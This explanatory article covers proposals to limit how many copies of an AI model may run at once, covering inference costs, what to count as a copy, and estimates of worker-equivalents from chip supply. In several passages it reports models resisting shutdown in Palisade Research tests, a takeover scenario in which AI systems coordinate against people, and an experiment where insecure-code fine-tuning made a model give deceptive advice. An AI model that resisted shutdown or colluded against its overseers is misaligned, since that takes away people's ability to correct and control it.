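# Limiting how many copies of an AI model may run at once

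## Why can an AI model be copied when a worker cannot?

A copy limit is any rule or device that restricts how many copies of an AI model may run at the same time. A trained model is a computer file, so whoever holds the file can duplicate it and run it on as many machines as they can get. A firm with an AI system that does accounts can run a second copy on spare computing hardware, but to hire a second accountant it has to find a person whom others have already raised and schooled. Some researchers and campaigners fear that AI systems could in this way come to outnumber people at work, inside companies and in public life, and a copy limit is one possible remedy.

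### What the file holds

Today's leading models are neural networks, which consist of many simple calculating units connected to one another. A model's weights are the numbers that record the strength of each connection. In training, the developer runs huge amounts of text, images and other examples through the network, and an algorithm adjusts the weights when the output is wrong. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model trained on enough nineteenth-century romantic poetry to write new poems in that style. What the model learned from those poems is stored in its weights.

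Bengio and colleagues estimate that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. The first stage of training alone uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months.

Inference is the use of the model after training. When someone asks for help with a trip, the chips combine the request with the weights to produce an itinerary. Engineers measure input and output in tokens, pieces of text that average about three quarters of an English word. A request of 8,000 tokens is therefore roughly 6,000 words, and a reply of 1,000 tokens is roughly 750 words. To produce one token, the chips carry out about one multiplication and one addition for every weight the model uses, plus further operations whose number grows with the length of the text so far. Each operation is one FLOP, and a chip's speed in FLOP/s is the number it can do in a second.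 Compute means computing power or the amount of calculation done with it.

An instance is one running stream of work by a model, with its own context, which is the text it works from. Two people talking to the same chatbot at the same time are using two instances, which have identical weights but don't share their conversations. An agent is an instance, or a set of them, that uses tools such as a web browser to carry out tasks with little supervision. An agent organising a conference might start one sub-agent to compare hotels and another to draft the invitations, so one person's request can lead to several instances without that person noticing.

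### Duplicating is cheap, running is not

Kimi K2.6 is an open-weight model, which means that anyone can download its weights and run them. It has about a trillion weights, which take up 500 gigabytes at half a byte each. A ten-gigabit-per-second connection can copy them in under seven minutes. The original stays in place, and nobody has to pay to train the model again.

But a model file does no work until chips run it. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (May 2026) calculates what it takes to run Kimi K2.6 on a rack of 72 Nvidia chips. At every step of output, the chips have to read 500 gigabytes of weights from memory, which takes a little under a millisecond. One reading can serve many instances, because the rack can compute the next token for every instance in the batch before it moves on. Adding instances therefore raises total output, up to about 870 instances. Beyond that, the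 chips are computing at full capacity, and each new instance only slows the others down. That limit assumes 8,000 tokens of input per request. With 25,000 tokens it drops to 130 instances, because the computation on each instance's context grows faster than the context does.

These numbers are idealised. When Epoch AI fitted its calculation to real test runs, the rack's estimated output fell by more than a third. The exact figures matter less here than the fact that one set of weights in memory can support hundreds of instances, while spare files in storage support none. Counting files would therefore be a very poor way to count AI workers.

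An extra instance of Kimi K2.6 may cost about $4 to run for every million output tokens (about 750,000 words) it produces. Moonshot, which makes the model, charges that price, and Epoch AI guesses that it is close to cost. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that benchmarks AI chips, puts the cost of the hardware alone at 6 cents per million tokens with about 1,200 streams running at once, and 71 cents with about 27, because fewer users share the same machinery. Output per megawatt falls in the same proportion, so a million tokens use about 0.06 kilowatt-hours with 1,200 streams and 0.7 with 27.

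Running an instance of an AI model costs little compared with a salary, but it always takes chips and electricity, and both are in limited supply. Epoch AI expects demand for tokens to outgrow the supply of chips, and notes that Anthropic, a leading AI developer, has already cut customers' quotas at peak hours. Copying AI "without limit" can therefore mean, at most, running as many copies as the available chips and power allow.

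Scarce chips could also make copies much more expensive than they are now. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, relays an argument by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel: if one high-end chip could run an AI software engineer as good as a human, firms should be willing to rent that chip for over $250,000 a year, about fifteen times the going rate. The argument depends on engineers' pay staying the same, which seems doubtful if there are millions of new artificial engineers. Still, it shows that today's token prices are a weak guide to what a very capable copy would cost.

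### A copy beside a new hire

Robin Hanson, now an economist at George Mason University, compared human workers with software copies long before present AI models existed. Hanson (1994), in *If Uploads Come First*, wrote about "uploads", hypothetical software copies of scanned human brains. A copy of an upload needs no childhood or professional training and can start work at once. He later told Gizmodo that one could train a single upload to be a good lawyer and then make a billion good lawyers. But he thought the population could grow only as fast as factories made artificial brains and bodies and somebody found the money to pay for them, much as chips limit the number of copies of an AI model.

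This part of the reasoning also applies to trained models, although they are not scanned brains. Each new worker needs about two decades of upbringing and schooling, whereas a developer pays to train a model once and spreads that cost over every instance that runs.

An AI instance can also run day and night for as long as someone pays for the chips, while a person works a shift and goes home. It also works faster on many tasks. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, estimated in October 2024 that AI systems could read a page in a couple of seconds and write one in about twenty, which he put at 10 to 100 times human speed. He added that slow software and the physical world would hold them back. Cells in a dish, for example, grow no faster when an AI runs the experiment. Because output per instance varies so much, a better unit for questions about jobs is the worker-equivalent, the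 amount of AI output that matches one person's working day on tasks the AI can do. One instance drafting routine letters might supply dozens of worker-equivalents, while another that spends its day waiting for laboratory results might supply less than one.

What an employee learns stays with that employee until he or she teaches somebody else. Instances of a model don't automatically share what they learn either, but the developer can collect lessons from their work and train them into the weights, which benefits every instance running on the updated weights. The developer can also put the lessons in a database that all instances consult. Bengio and colleagues describe both methods as ordinary practice after a model's release. Defects spread the same way, and asking a thousand copies for their opinion may produce something much closer to one opinion than to a thousand. Hanson expected this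 lack of variety to put families of copies at a disadvantage in creative trades but to matter little in fields like contract law, where standard quality is an advantage.

Copying could extend to whole organisations. In *What fully automated firms will look like*, Patel imagines firms duplicating entire proven teams, and an AI version of Google's chief executive replacing the company's 30,000 middle managers with as many copies of itself as the chips allow. Nobody has built such systems yet, and Patel probably underestimates how much of a job is specific to one workplace. Hanson notes that people learn most jobs by watching and working with colleagues, and that each job is a bit different from the last. Similarly, a new instance of a good accounting model starts without any information from a particular client's books. But once one instance has processed them, the operator can copy its context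 along with the weights, giving ten instances the same information about the client.

### Labour and influence

Copying AI models raises two concerns. The first is that employers could meet any rise in demand for work by running more instances, which would leave little demand for human labour. The second is that a very large population of AI systems, or whoever commands it, could have more influence than people in companies, politics and even war.

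In a 1994 article, Hanson expected wages to fall and thought that "one man, one vote" might need substantial modification. In *Economic Growth Assuming Machine Intelligence*, Hanson (1998) announced a growth model for machines that can substitute for human workers. The paper itself, *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, lets the machine population grow as fast as the demand for labour requires, while the human population grows slowly. Hanson did not advocate a limit. He thought that total wealth would rise, and that people would do better to accept uploads, or at worst tax them, than to try to delay them.

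In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 post on his blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, argued that AI systems no more capable than people could still overpower humanity by coming to outnumber and out-resource it. He supported this by calculating how many copies of the first such system could run on the hardware used to train it. In an interview, *Holden Karnofsky on how AIs might take over* (Wiblin and Harris, 2023), he explained that "unlike humans, you can just copy them". His argument doesn't depend on whether a machine could become vastly cleverer than any person, which is the subject of much of the debate about dangerous AI. It does assume that the systems would coordinate with each other against people, as he says at the start of the 2022 essay. Without that coordination, a large number of AI systems would not act as a single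 force, just as a large number of humans does not.

*Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei's October 2024 essay, defines "powerful AI" partly by the fact that the resources used to train it "can be repurposed to run millions of instances of it". Training a leading model takes an enormous cluster of chips, and when training ends, the same chips are free to run copies of the model. Amodei writes that these copies can work on unrelated tasks or collaborate as people do. He calls them collectively a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", the phrase most people now quote.

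In 2024 Amodei presented this mostly as good news, a workforce to cure diseases. In January 2026 he repeated the definition in *The Adolescence of Technology* as a warning, asking readers to imagine 50 million people, all more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, appearing somewhere in the world around 2027. He listed economic disruption separately from the danger that a dictator or a rogue company might use such a country to seize power. The second danger does not depend on Karnofsky's premise, since millions of perfectly obedient copies would serve that purpose.

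Fortune (2026) reported the millions of instances as a prediction, but in the essay they are part of a definition. The essay notes in brackets that the number matches projected cluster sizes for about 2027, but shows no calculation. It is reasonable to treat the figure as an informed insider's order-of-magnitude estimate, not a measurement. It also assumes that the developer uses the cluster to run copies of the model rather than to train the next one.

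### What a copy limit leaves alone

Several other proposals sound like a copy limit but would do something different. A limit on training restricts the development of new models, for instance by capping the FLOP used in one training run, but lets any number of copies of existing models run. The two kinds of limit overlap somewhat, because smaller training clusters would leave fewer chips to repurpose in the way Amodei describes, but a company could still buy chips for inference alone.

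A capability limit restricts how able a model may be. Newton (2026), in *Does intelligence need a hard cap?*, reported in October on an emerging push for such limits at The Curve, an annual conference in Berkeley for AI executives, officials and nonprofit leaders. If Karnofsky is right, a cap set at human level would not remove the danger, because his argument does not depend on models exceeding that level. A copy limit, by contrast, would permit one instance of a model far more able than any human expert.

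A ban on models copying themselves without permission restricts who may start a copy. It would let a company deliberately run ten million instances but prohibit an agent from setting up a single one on a stranger's server.

The policy most similar to a copy limit is a compute cap, a ceiling on FLOP or FLOP/s, which limits the number of instances indirectly. The number it allows depends on the size of the model, the efficiency of the software and how long each instance works on a problem. That last factor has become important because developers now get much of their improvement by letting models generate long chains of intermediate reasoning before they answer. An operator under a compute cap could choose between many quick instances and a few that reason at length, while a pure copy limit would give the operator strong reason to use as much compute as possible on each permitted instance.

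## What would a limit count as one copy?

Suppose a law allowed a company to run one hundred copies of a model. On the rack of 72 Nvidia chips in Epoch AI's example, an inspector could find one copy of Kimi K2.6, or nine, or more than a thousand, depending on whether the law counts sets of weights or conversations. The law could also count stored files, agents or amounts of computation. These units differ in who can observe them and in how easily an operator could comply and still get the same work done.

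### Files and loaded weights

Stored files are the easiest unit to define. Outsiders can count them only with access to the company's storage, where an auditor can compute a short fingerprint of each file and compare it with the original's. But changing one weight out of a trillion would give a file a new fingerprint without noticeably affecting the model. A limit on files would also hardly constrain anyone, since a company can load a single file onto every server it owns. It would make sense only as a precaution against theft.

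A loaded set is a full set of weights in the working memory of a group of chips, ready to run. The operator can count loaded sets from its own records, and a cloud company that rents out the chips could require its customers to report them. But the number depends partly on how the operator chooses to divide up the chips. The rack has 13.4 terabytes of memory and Kimi K2.6 takes up half a terabyte, so 26 sets would fit if the chips needed almost no memory for anything else. Lambda, a cloud company, runs the model on a server with eight chips of the same generation, and at eight chips per set the rack would hold nine sets. Epoch AI assumes in its calculation that the rack holds one set, spread over all 72 chips.

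Large operators also split the work on a single request between two groups of chips, one that processes the prompt and one that generates the reply. Analytics Vidhya's *DeepSeek #OpenSourceWeek Day 6* (2025) includes a diagram of such a system at DeepSeek, a Chinese developer. Each group needs its own loaded set of weights, so one conversation uses two sets, and each set also serves many other conversations. If a limit applied to loaded sets, an operator would run more conversations through each one.

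### How many conversations fit in one loaded model

Epoch AI's arithmetic shows how far that can go. To write a reply of 1,000 tokens, the chips have to read the weights from memory 1,000 times. This takes about 869 milliseconds in total, whether one person is waiting or several hundred. Each person then adds half a millisecond for reading the KV cache, a store of intermediate results that saves the chips from processing the whole conversation again at every step. Computation takes 1.5 milliseconds per person, two thirds of it for the 8,000-token prompt. The chips can read and compute at the same time, so a batch of $B$ people takes as long as the slower of the two:

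$$t = \max(869 + 0.5B,\; 1.5B)\ \text{milliseconds}$$

This gives 0.87 seconds for one person and 1.3 seconds for 869 people, so the rack can serve all 869 while making each wait only about 50% longer than one person would alone. Above 869 people, computation is the slower part, so total output stops growing. With 25,000-token prompts, it stops growing at 130 people.

Neither number is a maximum. The KV cache for one of the shorter conversations is about 280 megabytes, so the rack's memory could hold about 46,000 of them alongside the weights, but the replies would be intolerably slow. Epoch AI assumes that users will accept no less than 35 tokens per second. After correcting its model against real test runs, it estimates that the rack can produce 400,000 tokens per second, enough for about 11,000 people at that speed. Measurements by SemiAnalysis suggest far fewer. In its benchmark, about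 1,200 simultaneous requests each received 64 tokens per second, or 77,000 in total, and the same total would serve 2,200 people at 35 tokens per second.

At the other extreme, SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles* describe TileRT, software that dedicates an eight-chip server to one request at a time. One loaded model can therefore count as one copy or thousands. A regulator who set a fixed number of copies per loaded model would have to revise it whenever customers began to write longer prompts.

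### Instances and their speed

Instances are closer to what most people mean by copies. The provider can count them exactly because its software must track every open request. Outsiders can estimate the number from totals the provider publishes. For example, DeepSeek's system wrote 168 billion tokens in 24 hours in early 2025, at 20 to 22 tokens per second for each stream, according to Analytics Vidhya. That is an average of roughly 90,000 instances running at once.

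However, a limit on instances does not limit their speed, and one instance at 350 tokens per second writes as much as ten at 35. Providers already sell faster output. Anthropic's *Fast mode* runs the same Claude model at up to 2.5 times the usual output speed, with no change in its capabilities. Xiaomi announced that *MiMo-V2.5-Pro-UltraSpeed* generates more than 1,000 tokens per second from a model with a trillion weights. Gizchina (2026) reported that this service costs three times the standard rate for about ten times the speed. A firm licensed for a hundred instances could use it to get as much output as a thousand instances at standard speed.

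The provider pays for this speed in total output. SemiAnalysis measured the trade-off for Kimi K2.6 on the 72-chip rack. The last column here is the product of the first two:

| Tokens per second for each instance | Instances at once | Tokens per second in total |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | about 1,203 | about 77,000 |
| 103 | about 167 | about 17,000 |
| 141 | about 27 | about 3,800 |

Slightly more than doubling the speed cuts total output by a factor of twenty. SemiAnalysis' *Running Kimi K3 on GB200 NVL72* reports a smaller penalty for a newer model doing agentic coding, where going from 30 to 150 tokens per second cuts each chip's throughput by four fifths. So where chips are scarce, an instance limit would somewhat reduce the amount of AI work, but by making operators use their chips inefficiently.

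Running an agent faster doesn't help while it waits for a laboratory result, but the operator can save its context to disk and give the chips to another agent in the meantime. DeepSeek already reuses saved contexts, and loaded 342 billion of that day's 608 billion input tokens from disk. A company could have thousands of jobs open while running only a hundred instances at a time. If the law counted saved contexts as copies to prevent this, it would also count every old chat that a user might reopen.

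Operators could also merge instances. An operator can put ten customers' letters into one prompt and ask for ten replies, and the log will show a single instance.

### Agents and their sub-agents

A register of agents would count larger units, such as the assistant that manages a household's internet connection. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) imagine a Claude assistant that starts seventeen copies of itself to find out why the connection is slow. Some of the copies consult a model from a second company, and a group of small open-weight models examines the router. Months later the FBI calls because something in this group has used a defence contractor's network without permission. By then the small models no longer exist, and nobody can say whether Claude and its copies were one agent or eighteen.

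Moonshot advertises that Kimi K2.5 can direct up to 100 sub-agents on a task. If a limit did not count sub-agents, an operator could register one coordinator and have it start all the others. If the limit did count them, the coordinator could instead do the jobs one after another at high speed, or buy help from another company's model. The operator can log every sub-agent it starts, but the requests a website receives from them may all come from one account, or from a hundred accounts that appear unrelated.

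An agent may also outlast all its parts. Arbel and colleagues describe one whose weights, standing instructions and conversation all change over time, so it is unclear when the original agent stops existing. A registrar could resolve this by letting the agent keep its registration number for as long as the owner wants, much as a company keeps its registration when its staff changes. But the register would then list owners' projects without showing how many AI systems were working on them.

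### Tokens and operations

Providers already count tokens because they charge for them. A customer cannot avoid such a count by splitting a job among more instances. OpenAI, for example, counts all of a customer's fast mode traffic toward the same ramp rate limit, even if it comes from different projects.

A legal limit would need to specify which tokens count. DeepSeek's system handled 776 billion input and output tokens that day, but only 434 billion excluding input read from disk. Tokens from different models are also not equivalent. A large model may solve a problem in 500 tokens that a small one fails to solve in 5,000, so a token limit would encourage operators to use the largest model they could afford. Developers could also redesign tokens so that each covered more text.

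Setting the limit in FLOP/s avoids some of this. Kimi K2.6 uses 32 billion of its trillion weights for each token, which takes about 64 billion operations, plus those that depend on the length of the context. The rack can perform 720 quadrillion operations per second on four-bit numbers. Anyone who knows the number and type of chips can work out that capacity without seeing the model or its users' conversations. The capacity is an upper limit. Epoch AI's fit to the test runs implies that the chips reach about 65 percent of it even when computation is the bottleneck. Measuring the operations they actually perform would require a meter inside the data centre.

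An operator with a fixed number of chips can still get more output from them through speculative decoding, in which a small draft model predicts several tokens ahead and the main model checks all the predictions in one pass. Epoch AI estimates that this raises the chips' total output by 1.6 to 2 times. Speculative decoding also makes models harder to count, because each conversation involves two of them.

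### Variants and smaller imitations

Developers often fine-tune a finished model, which means training it further on a small set of examples for a particular purpose. Beckmann and Butlin point out in *Where is the Mind?* (2026) that the change can be as small as adding one fixed list of numbers to the signals that pass through the network. A server can therefore hold one common set of weights and apply a different small addition for each customer. If each variant had its own allowance of copies, a company could quickly create as many allowances as it wanted by fine-tuning more variants.

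It seems better to treat variants as copies where the concern is the amount of work. But where the concern is responsibility, a small change to a model can matter a great deal. Beckmann and Butlin recount an experiment in which Betley and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure computer code. That model expressed anti-human views or gave violent or deceptive advice on half of the test questions, none of which had to do with the code. A control model trained on secure code never did. No one who had vetted the original would want to vouch for that variant just because the two shared nearly all their weights.

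Distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model to imitate the outputs of a large one, is harder to deal with. The small model has its own weights, so comparing files will not reveal its origin, and an inspector would need the training records. If the law counted distilled models as copies, lawmakers would have to decide how much imitation is enough, since a model may learn from the text of several others. If the law did not count them, the operator could move routine work to the small model and save its allowance of copies for the rest. A compute cap does not require deciding whether a distilled model is a copy.

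### What is an individual AI?

Philosophers face the same difficulty, because if AI systems might have minds or interests, it matters how many of them there are. Shiller (2025), in *How many digital minds can dance on the streaming multiprocessors*, considers a cluster of chips that interweaves the computations for many chats, as happens in a batch on Epoch AI's rack. Supposing that one such chat would be conscious if it ran alone, Shiller finds two coherent positions, that the cluster contains many minds or that it contains at most one, and no clear way to decide between them.

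Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, identifies the individual with a virtual entity bound to a conversation thread. According to Beckmann and Butlin's summary, he rejects the weights because they stay the same during a conversation and produce wildly different behaviour in different conversations. He rejects the hardware because a chat can move from a server in New York to one in Texas, and because each server handles many other chats at the same time. On his view, the individual survives even when the provider switches the conversation to a different model.

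Jonathan Birch draws the opposite conclusion from the same facts. He thinks only the transcript and the similarity of the weights connect one step of a conversation to the next, and that this is too little for a lasting mind. Keeling and Street (2026) call this position illusionism because it treats the character in the chat as the user's projection.

Beckmann and Butlin reply to both by looking at how the models work. When a model predicts a token, it draws on the KV cache for all the earlier tokens, which contains much more than the transcript. In Llama 3 70B, a fairly small model, predicting the token after the first 100 draws on 64,000 separate links to them. In one experiment, researchers asked Claude for a second line to rhyme with "grab it". They found a representation of "rabbit" inside the model before it had written any of that line, and the cache carried this plan forward to the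 end of the line.

If the conversation moves to another server with the same model, that server normally rebuilds the cache almost exactly from the transcript. A different model cannot use the old cache and may work towards a different rhyme. Beckmann and Butlin therefore favour the virtual instance, one model in one conversation, over Chalmers's thread. A chat that switches models halfway would contain two individuals by their count and one by his. Their argument is a good one against Birch's claim that only the transcript connects the steps, but it doesn't show that the connections are the kind that make a mind.

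They also take seriously the idea that the individual is a persona, a stable character such as the helpful assistant that developers train their models to play. In one version, all of a model's conversations as the same persona belong to a single individual. A million ordinary chats with Claude would then count as one individual, rather than the million counted under the virtual-instance view. Counting this way requires boundaries between personas. Lu and colleagues had three open-weight models play 275 characters and found that the characters differed most in how closely they resembled the usual assistant. Since that resemblance is a matter of degree, somebody would have to decide where one persona stops and the next begins.

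*This Is So Claude!* (2026) reports six candidates for what counts as one AI, including a model's whole lineage and the model together with the software around it. *Functional Selves and AI Welfare* (2026) adds that two systems might share one self and still be two beings whose welfare counts separately, so agreeing on what makes a self would not settle how many beings to count.

Legislators probably don't need to wait for an answer. Jones and colleagues, whom Beckmann and Butlin cite, argue that one can count AI systems at different levels for different purposes. Shiller (2026) does much the same in *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, which forecasts the number of AI systems with traits such as stable goals and a personality. If a model on one cluster serves as a "virtual friend" to a hundred people, he counts it as a hundred, because he is interested in people's relationships with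 these systems. He notes that counting operations would avoid the identity question, but that one would then need some idea of what the totals mean.

### Matching the unit to the concern

If the concern is jobs, computation is the best of these units. An employer can replace ten clerks with ten slow instances or one fast one, and merging, pausing or renaming instances leaves the number of operations roughly unchanged. The weakness of FLOP/s is that the amount of computation needed to match one worker changes with every new model, so a fixed limit would allow more and more work as software improved. But a regulator can revise its estimate of that amount periodically, whereas an operator under an instance limit can change the count overnight without changing the work.

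Counting computation or instances would not be much use in public consultations. One instance writing 35 tokens per second around the clock produces about 2.3 million words a day, enough for 11,000 comments of 200 words each. Even a limit of one instance per person would let one person swamp a consultation. Officials reading the comments need to know whether they represent 11,000 different people. Arbel and colleagues call this information "thin" identity, which links each action of an AI system to a responsible human and does not depend on any theory of what an individual AI is.

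Companies are a similar case, since one instance could run a thousand of them in turn. Arbel and colleagues propose a special type of corporation for AI systems to run. Each corporation would have a publicly recorded human owner and a digital certificate for every action it takes. The law would then count corporations and owners, regardless of how many instances worked inside each corporation.

The proposed corporations are meant to do more than link AI systems to their owners. To deter AI systems themselves, for example with fines, the law needs "thick" identity, which groups instances by the goals they share. Otherwise a penalty may fall on a copy whose fate doesn't matter to the culprit. Nobody has tried this, but in theory such groups would form without a regulator's help, because the AI systems in charge of a corporation's money would keep out others with different goals.

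There is a little evidence on whether models treat their copies as themselves. Palisade Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, told models that they would never run again if the machine holding their only copy shut down. Models that already resisted shutdown then resisted more often. Arbel and colleagues infer that some models extend self-interested concern to their copies, but the new wording was also more alarming, which alone might explain the result. Giving AI systems their own votes would require reliable thick identity, since an owner could otherwise create voters by copying a file.

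But identity is not the right unit for every political concern. Karnofsky's fear that AI systems could overpower people, and Amodei's that a dictator could use millions of them to seize power, both depend on how much those systems can do. A register could list every system under its owner's name without lessening either danger, whereas a compute cap would at least reduce how much work the systems could do.

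## How many copies can the world's chips run?

A compute cap has an effect only if it lies below the amount of compute that operators would otherwise use. Whether a given cap allows a thousand copies or a billion depends on a division that every published estimate performs in some form:

$$\text{copies} = \frac{\text{compute available}}{\text{compute per instance}}$$

Chip sales give a fairly good estimate of the compute available. The compute per instance is harder to estimate because it depends on the model's size and context length. Comparing the number of copies with a human workforce also requires deciding how many tokens make up a day's work, and serious guesses range from 48,000 to 8 million.

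### Early estimates

The first estimates assumed that a developer would run the finished model on as much compute as it took to train. In a 2022 essay on Cold Takes, Karnofsky supposed that training the first human-level AI system would take $10^{30}$ FLOP and that each copy would need $10^{14}$ FLOP/s to run. The compute used for training could then run one copy for $10^{16}$ seconds (about 300 million years), or several hundred million copies for a year each. Karnofsky compared that many copies to 5 to 10 percent of the world's working-age population.

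He took these inputs from a forecasting report by Ajeya Cotra and adjusted them for a system arriving around 2036. He assumed that running a copy would take a tenth of the computing power in Cotra's central estimate, and that training the system would take about 50,000 times as much as training OpenAI's GPT-4. His estimate of hundreds of millions of copies therefore applies to a developer with vastly more hardware than OpenAI had when it trained GPT-4.

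Tom Davidson, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, applied the same method to GPT-4. *Counting AGIs*, an essay on how many human-level AI systems their first developer could run, describes his calculation. Davidson estimated that GPT-4's training used $3 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP over 115 days, which implies that the cluster ran at $3 \times 10^{18}$ FLOP/s. He also estimated that the model had 500 billion weights, so each token would take $10^{12}$ operations and the cluster could produce 3 million tokens per second. At 10 tokens per second per copy, a generous figure for how fast one person writes, speaks and thinks, the cluster could run 300,000 copies.

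Davidson assumed that each of the next two generations would have ten times as many weights and ten times as much training data as the one before. Training compute then grows a hundredfold per generation while the compute needed per token grows only tenfold, which gives 3 million copies of GPT-5 and 30 million of GPT-6.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a more aggressive estimate in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. He expected the cost of a token to stay roughly flat, because GPT-4 cost less per token at its release than GPT-3 had at its own, despite being a much better model. He also assumed a human pace of 100 tokens per minute, a sixth of Davidson's figure. On these assumptions, he thought developers could run many millions of human-level systems, perhaps the equivalent of 100 million people.

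These calculations are now mainly of historical interest. Large developers always keep a big share of their chips for inference, so the size of one training run is a poor guide to how many copies they can run. Current models also write long chains of reasoning before they answer, so a model that writes at the speed of human thought may not get as much done as a human.

### From tokens to workers

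In October 2025, Epoch AI instead used figures for OpenAI's actual business. It inferred from press reports that OpenAI had about 480,000 H100-equivalents for running models. The H100-equivalent, the usual unit for such totals, is named after an Nvidia chip, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* defines it as 1,979 trillion eight-bit operations per second. Chips running models reach only 5 to 30 percent of their rated speed, so OpenAI's chips could perform about $10^{25}$ FLOP per day. At 100 to 600 billion FLOP per token, GPT-5 could produce 10 to 100 trillion tokens per day.

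As a check, Epoch AI also made an estimate from usage. ChatGPT was sending about 4 billion messages a day. At 4,000 tokens each, that is 16 trillion tokens a day, and adding a quarter for companies that reach the model through their own software brings the total to 20 trillion. Combining the two approaches gave a median estimate of 19 trillion.

People think at about 380 words per minute, or 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day. At that rate, OpenAI's 19 trillion tokens a day equal the output of 80 million workers. But this assumes that a GPT-5 token gets as much done as a token of human thought. Epoch AI therefore tried a second conversion, using data from METR, a research organisation that compares AI systems with people on the same software tasks. GPT-5 typically used 100,000 to 1 million tokens on a task that takes a person an hour. An eight-hour day is then 0.8 to 8 million tokens, and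 OpenAI's output equals that of 2.4 to 24 million workers.

Epoch AI's combined estimate had a median of 7 million worker-equivalents and a 90 percent interval from 400,000 to about 300 million. The top of that interval is about 750 times the bottom, so the median is not very informative by itself.

01.me's *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026), a post on a personal blog, takes a cruder approach and treats one model writing 100 tokens per second during office hours as one employee. That is 57.6 million tokens per month, or 2.9 million per working day. The table applies each conversion to the same 19 trillion tokens:

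| Basis for one workday | Tokens per workday | Worker-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner: 100 tokens per minute | 48,000 | about 400 million |
| Epoch AI: speed of human thought | 240,000 | about 80 million |
| Davidson: 10 tokens per second | 288,000 | about 66 million |
| 01.me: 100 tokens per second | 2.9 million | about 7 million |
| Epoch AI: GPT-5 on METR's tasks | 0.8 to 8 million | 2.4 to 24 million |

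The conversion from METR's tasks is the best of these because it is based on the tokens a model actually used for work that people had also done, but it covers only software. Epoch AI notes that GPT-5 translates text with far fewer tokens than one would estimate from a human translator's thinking time, and other kinds of office work may need far more.

Meta's token use provides a rough check on the conversion from tokens to workers in an ordinary company. Its 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in one month, which Epoch AI converts to about 1 million output tokens per employee per day. If a day's human work takes 8 million tokens, each employee had the equivalent of an eighth of an extra worker. If it takes 800,000, each had one and a quarter, which would have in effect more than doubled Meta's workforce. That is hard to believe, so either 800,000 tokens is too few for a typical day's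 work or employees discarded much of what the models wrote.

### Why brain-based estimates come out lower

Some earlier work divided the available compute by the computing power of a human brain, commonly estimated at $10^{15}$ FLOP/s. OpenAI's $10^{25}$ FLOP per day is about $1.2 \times 10^{20}$ FLOP/s, so this method gives about 100,000 workers. That is about 70 times smaller than Epoch AI's own estimate, though Epoch AI describes it as 500 times smaller.

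The two estimates differ because the methods assign different amounts of computation to a worker. A brain at $10^{15}$ FLOP/s performs nearly $10^{20}$ operations in 24 hours. GPT-5, at 0.8 to 8 million tokens per workday, performs between $8 \times 10^{16}$ and $5 \times 10^{18}$. Part of the gap arises because the brain also runs during the sixteen hours a day when its owner isn't working. Most of it arises because the brain-based method estimates the computation needed to match everything a brain does, while the token-based method estimates what GPT-5 needs for the tasks it can already do. If the remaining human tasks turn out to need much more computation, the brain-based figure could become the better guide, though nobody knows the brain's FLOP/s with any precision.

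### The world's chips in 2026

By the end of 2025, Nvidia had sold about 3.4 million of its Blackwell chips, the GB200 and GB300, which made up roughly 40 percent of the world's AI computing power. Epoch AI calculated in May 2026 that if all of them ran Kimi K2.6 and gave every user at least 35 tokens per second, they could produce between 500 million and 20 billion output tokens per second, depending on how much text each request contains.

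The last three columns below convert these rates into instances, daily output and worker-equivalents, assuming 0.8 to 8 million tokens per workday. METR's data is for GPT-5, but Kimi K2.6 is about as capable as GPT-5 was at its release, so using data from both models is tolerable.

| Input per request | Output tokens per second | Instances at 35 tokens per second | Output tokens per day | Worker-equivalents |
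|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 tokens | 20 billion | 570 million | $1.7 \times 10^{15}$ | 220 million to 2.2 billion |
| 25,000 tokens | 6 billion | 170 million | $5.2 \times 10^{14}$ | 65 to 650 million |
| 128,000 tokens | 500 million | 14 million | $4.3 \times 10^{13}$ | 5 to 54 million |

The full range runs from 5 million, a modest addition to the world's workforce, to about 2 billion, equal to a large fraction of it. The length of the context accounts for a factor of 40 of the difference, and the number of tokens in a workday for another factor of 10.

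Long contexts use more of the chips' capacity, partly because the chips reread the KV cache, their store of intermediate results, for every new token. For Kimi K2.6 the cache grows to about 4.5 gigabytes at 128,000 tokens, so a rack with room for 46,000 short conversations has room for only about 2,900 long ones. The first pass through the prompt also takes much more computation, because the model compares each token with all the earlier ones.

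The same figures show how much the formula's denominator can vary for a single model. Dividing these chips' total rated speed by the number of instances gives about $7 \times 10^{13}$ FLOP/s per instance for short requests, slightly less than Karnofsky assumed, and about $3 \times 10^{15}$ for the longest requests, more than the usual estimate for a brain.

Agents tend to need more hardware per copy because their contexts are long. An agent's context holds its instructions, the files it has opened, the results its tools have returned and its earlier steps. Agentic coding requests average about 25,000 tokens of input, and a long session can reach several hundred thousand. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) found that long-context agent work now dominates the traffic on commercial inference servers. The first row therefore describes people chatting with AI, while the other two are more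 relevant to concerns about AI systems replacing or outnumbering workers.

The bottom row is probably too pessimistic. Epoch AI treats every request as a new prompt, but an agent takes many steps with nearly the same context, and the server can store intermediate results and reuse them. Quilici and colleagues report a reuse rate above 95 percent in their test data. By Epoch AI's formulas, the first pass through the prompt accounts for most of the work at 128,000 tokens, so reuse on that scale could raise output severalfold. The chips would still have to reread the stored results for every token, though, and 01.me's estimate leaves this out by counting the work of processing input as roughly zero. For agents of this quality, tens of millions to a few hundred million worker-equivalents seems a reasonable guess if operators devote every Blackwell chip to running them.

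Direct measurement may soon narrow the range. Artificial Analysis' *AA-AgentPerf Methodology* describes a benchmark that runs many agents at once on one server and records total throughput per chip, per megawatt and per dollar of rental cost. Its throughput figure includes input tokens that the server reads back from storage, so dividing it by 0.8 to 8 million output tokens would overstate the number of workers.

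### How fast the number is growing

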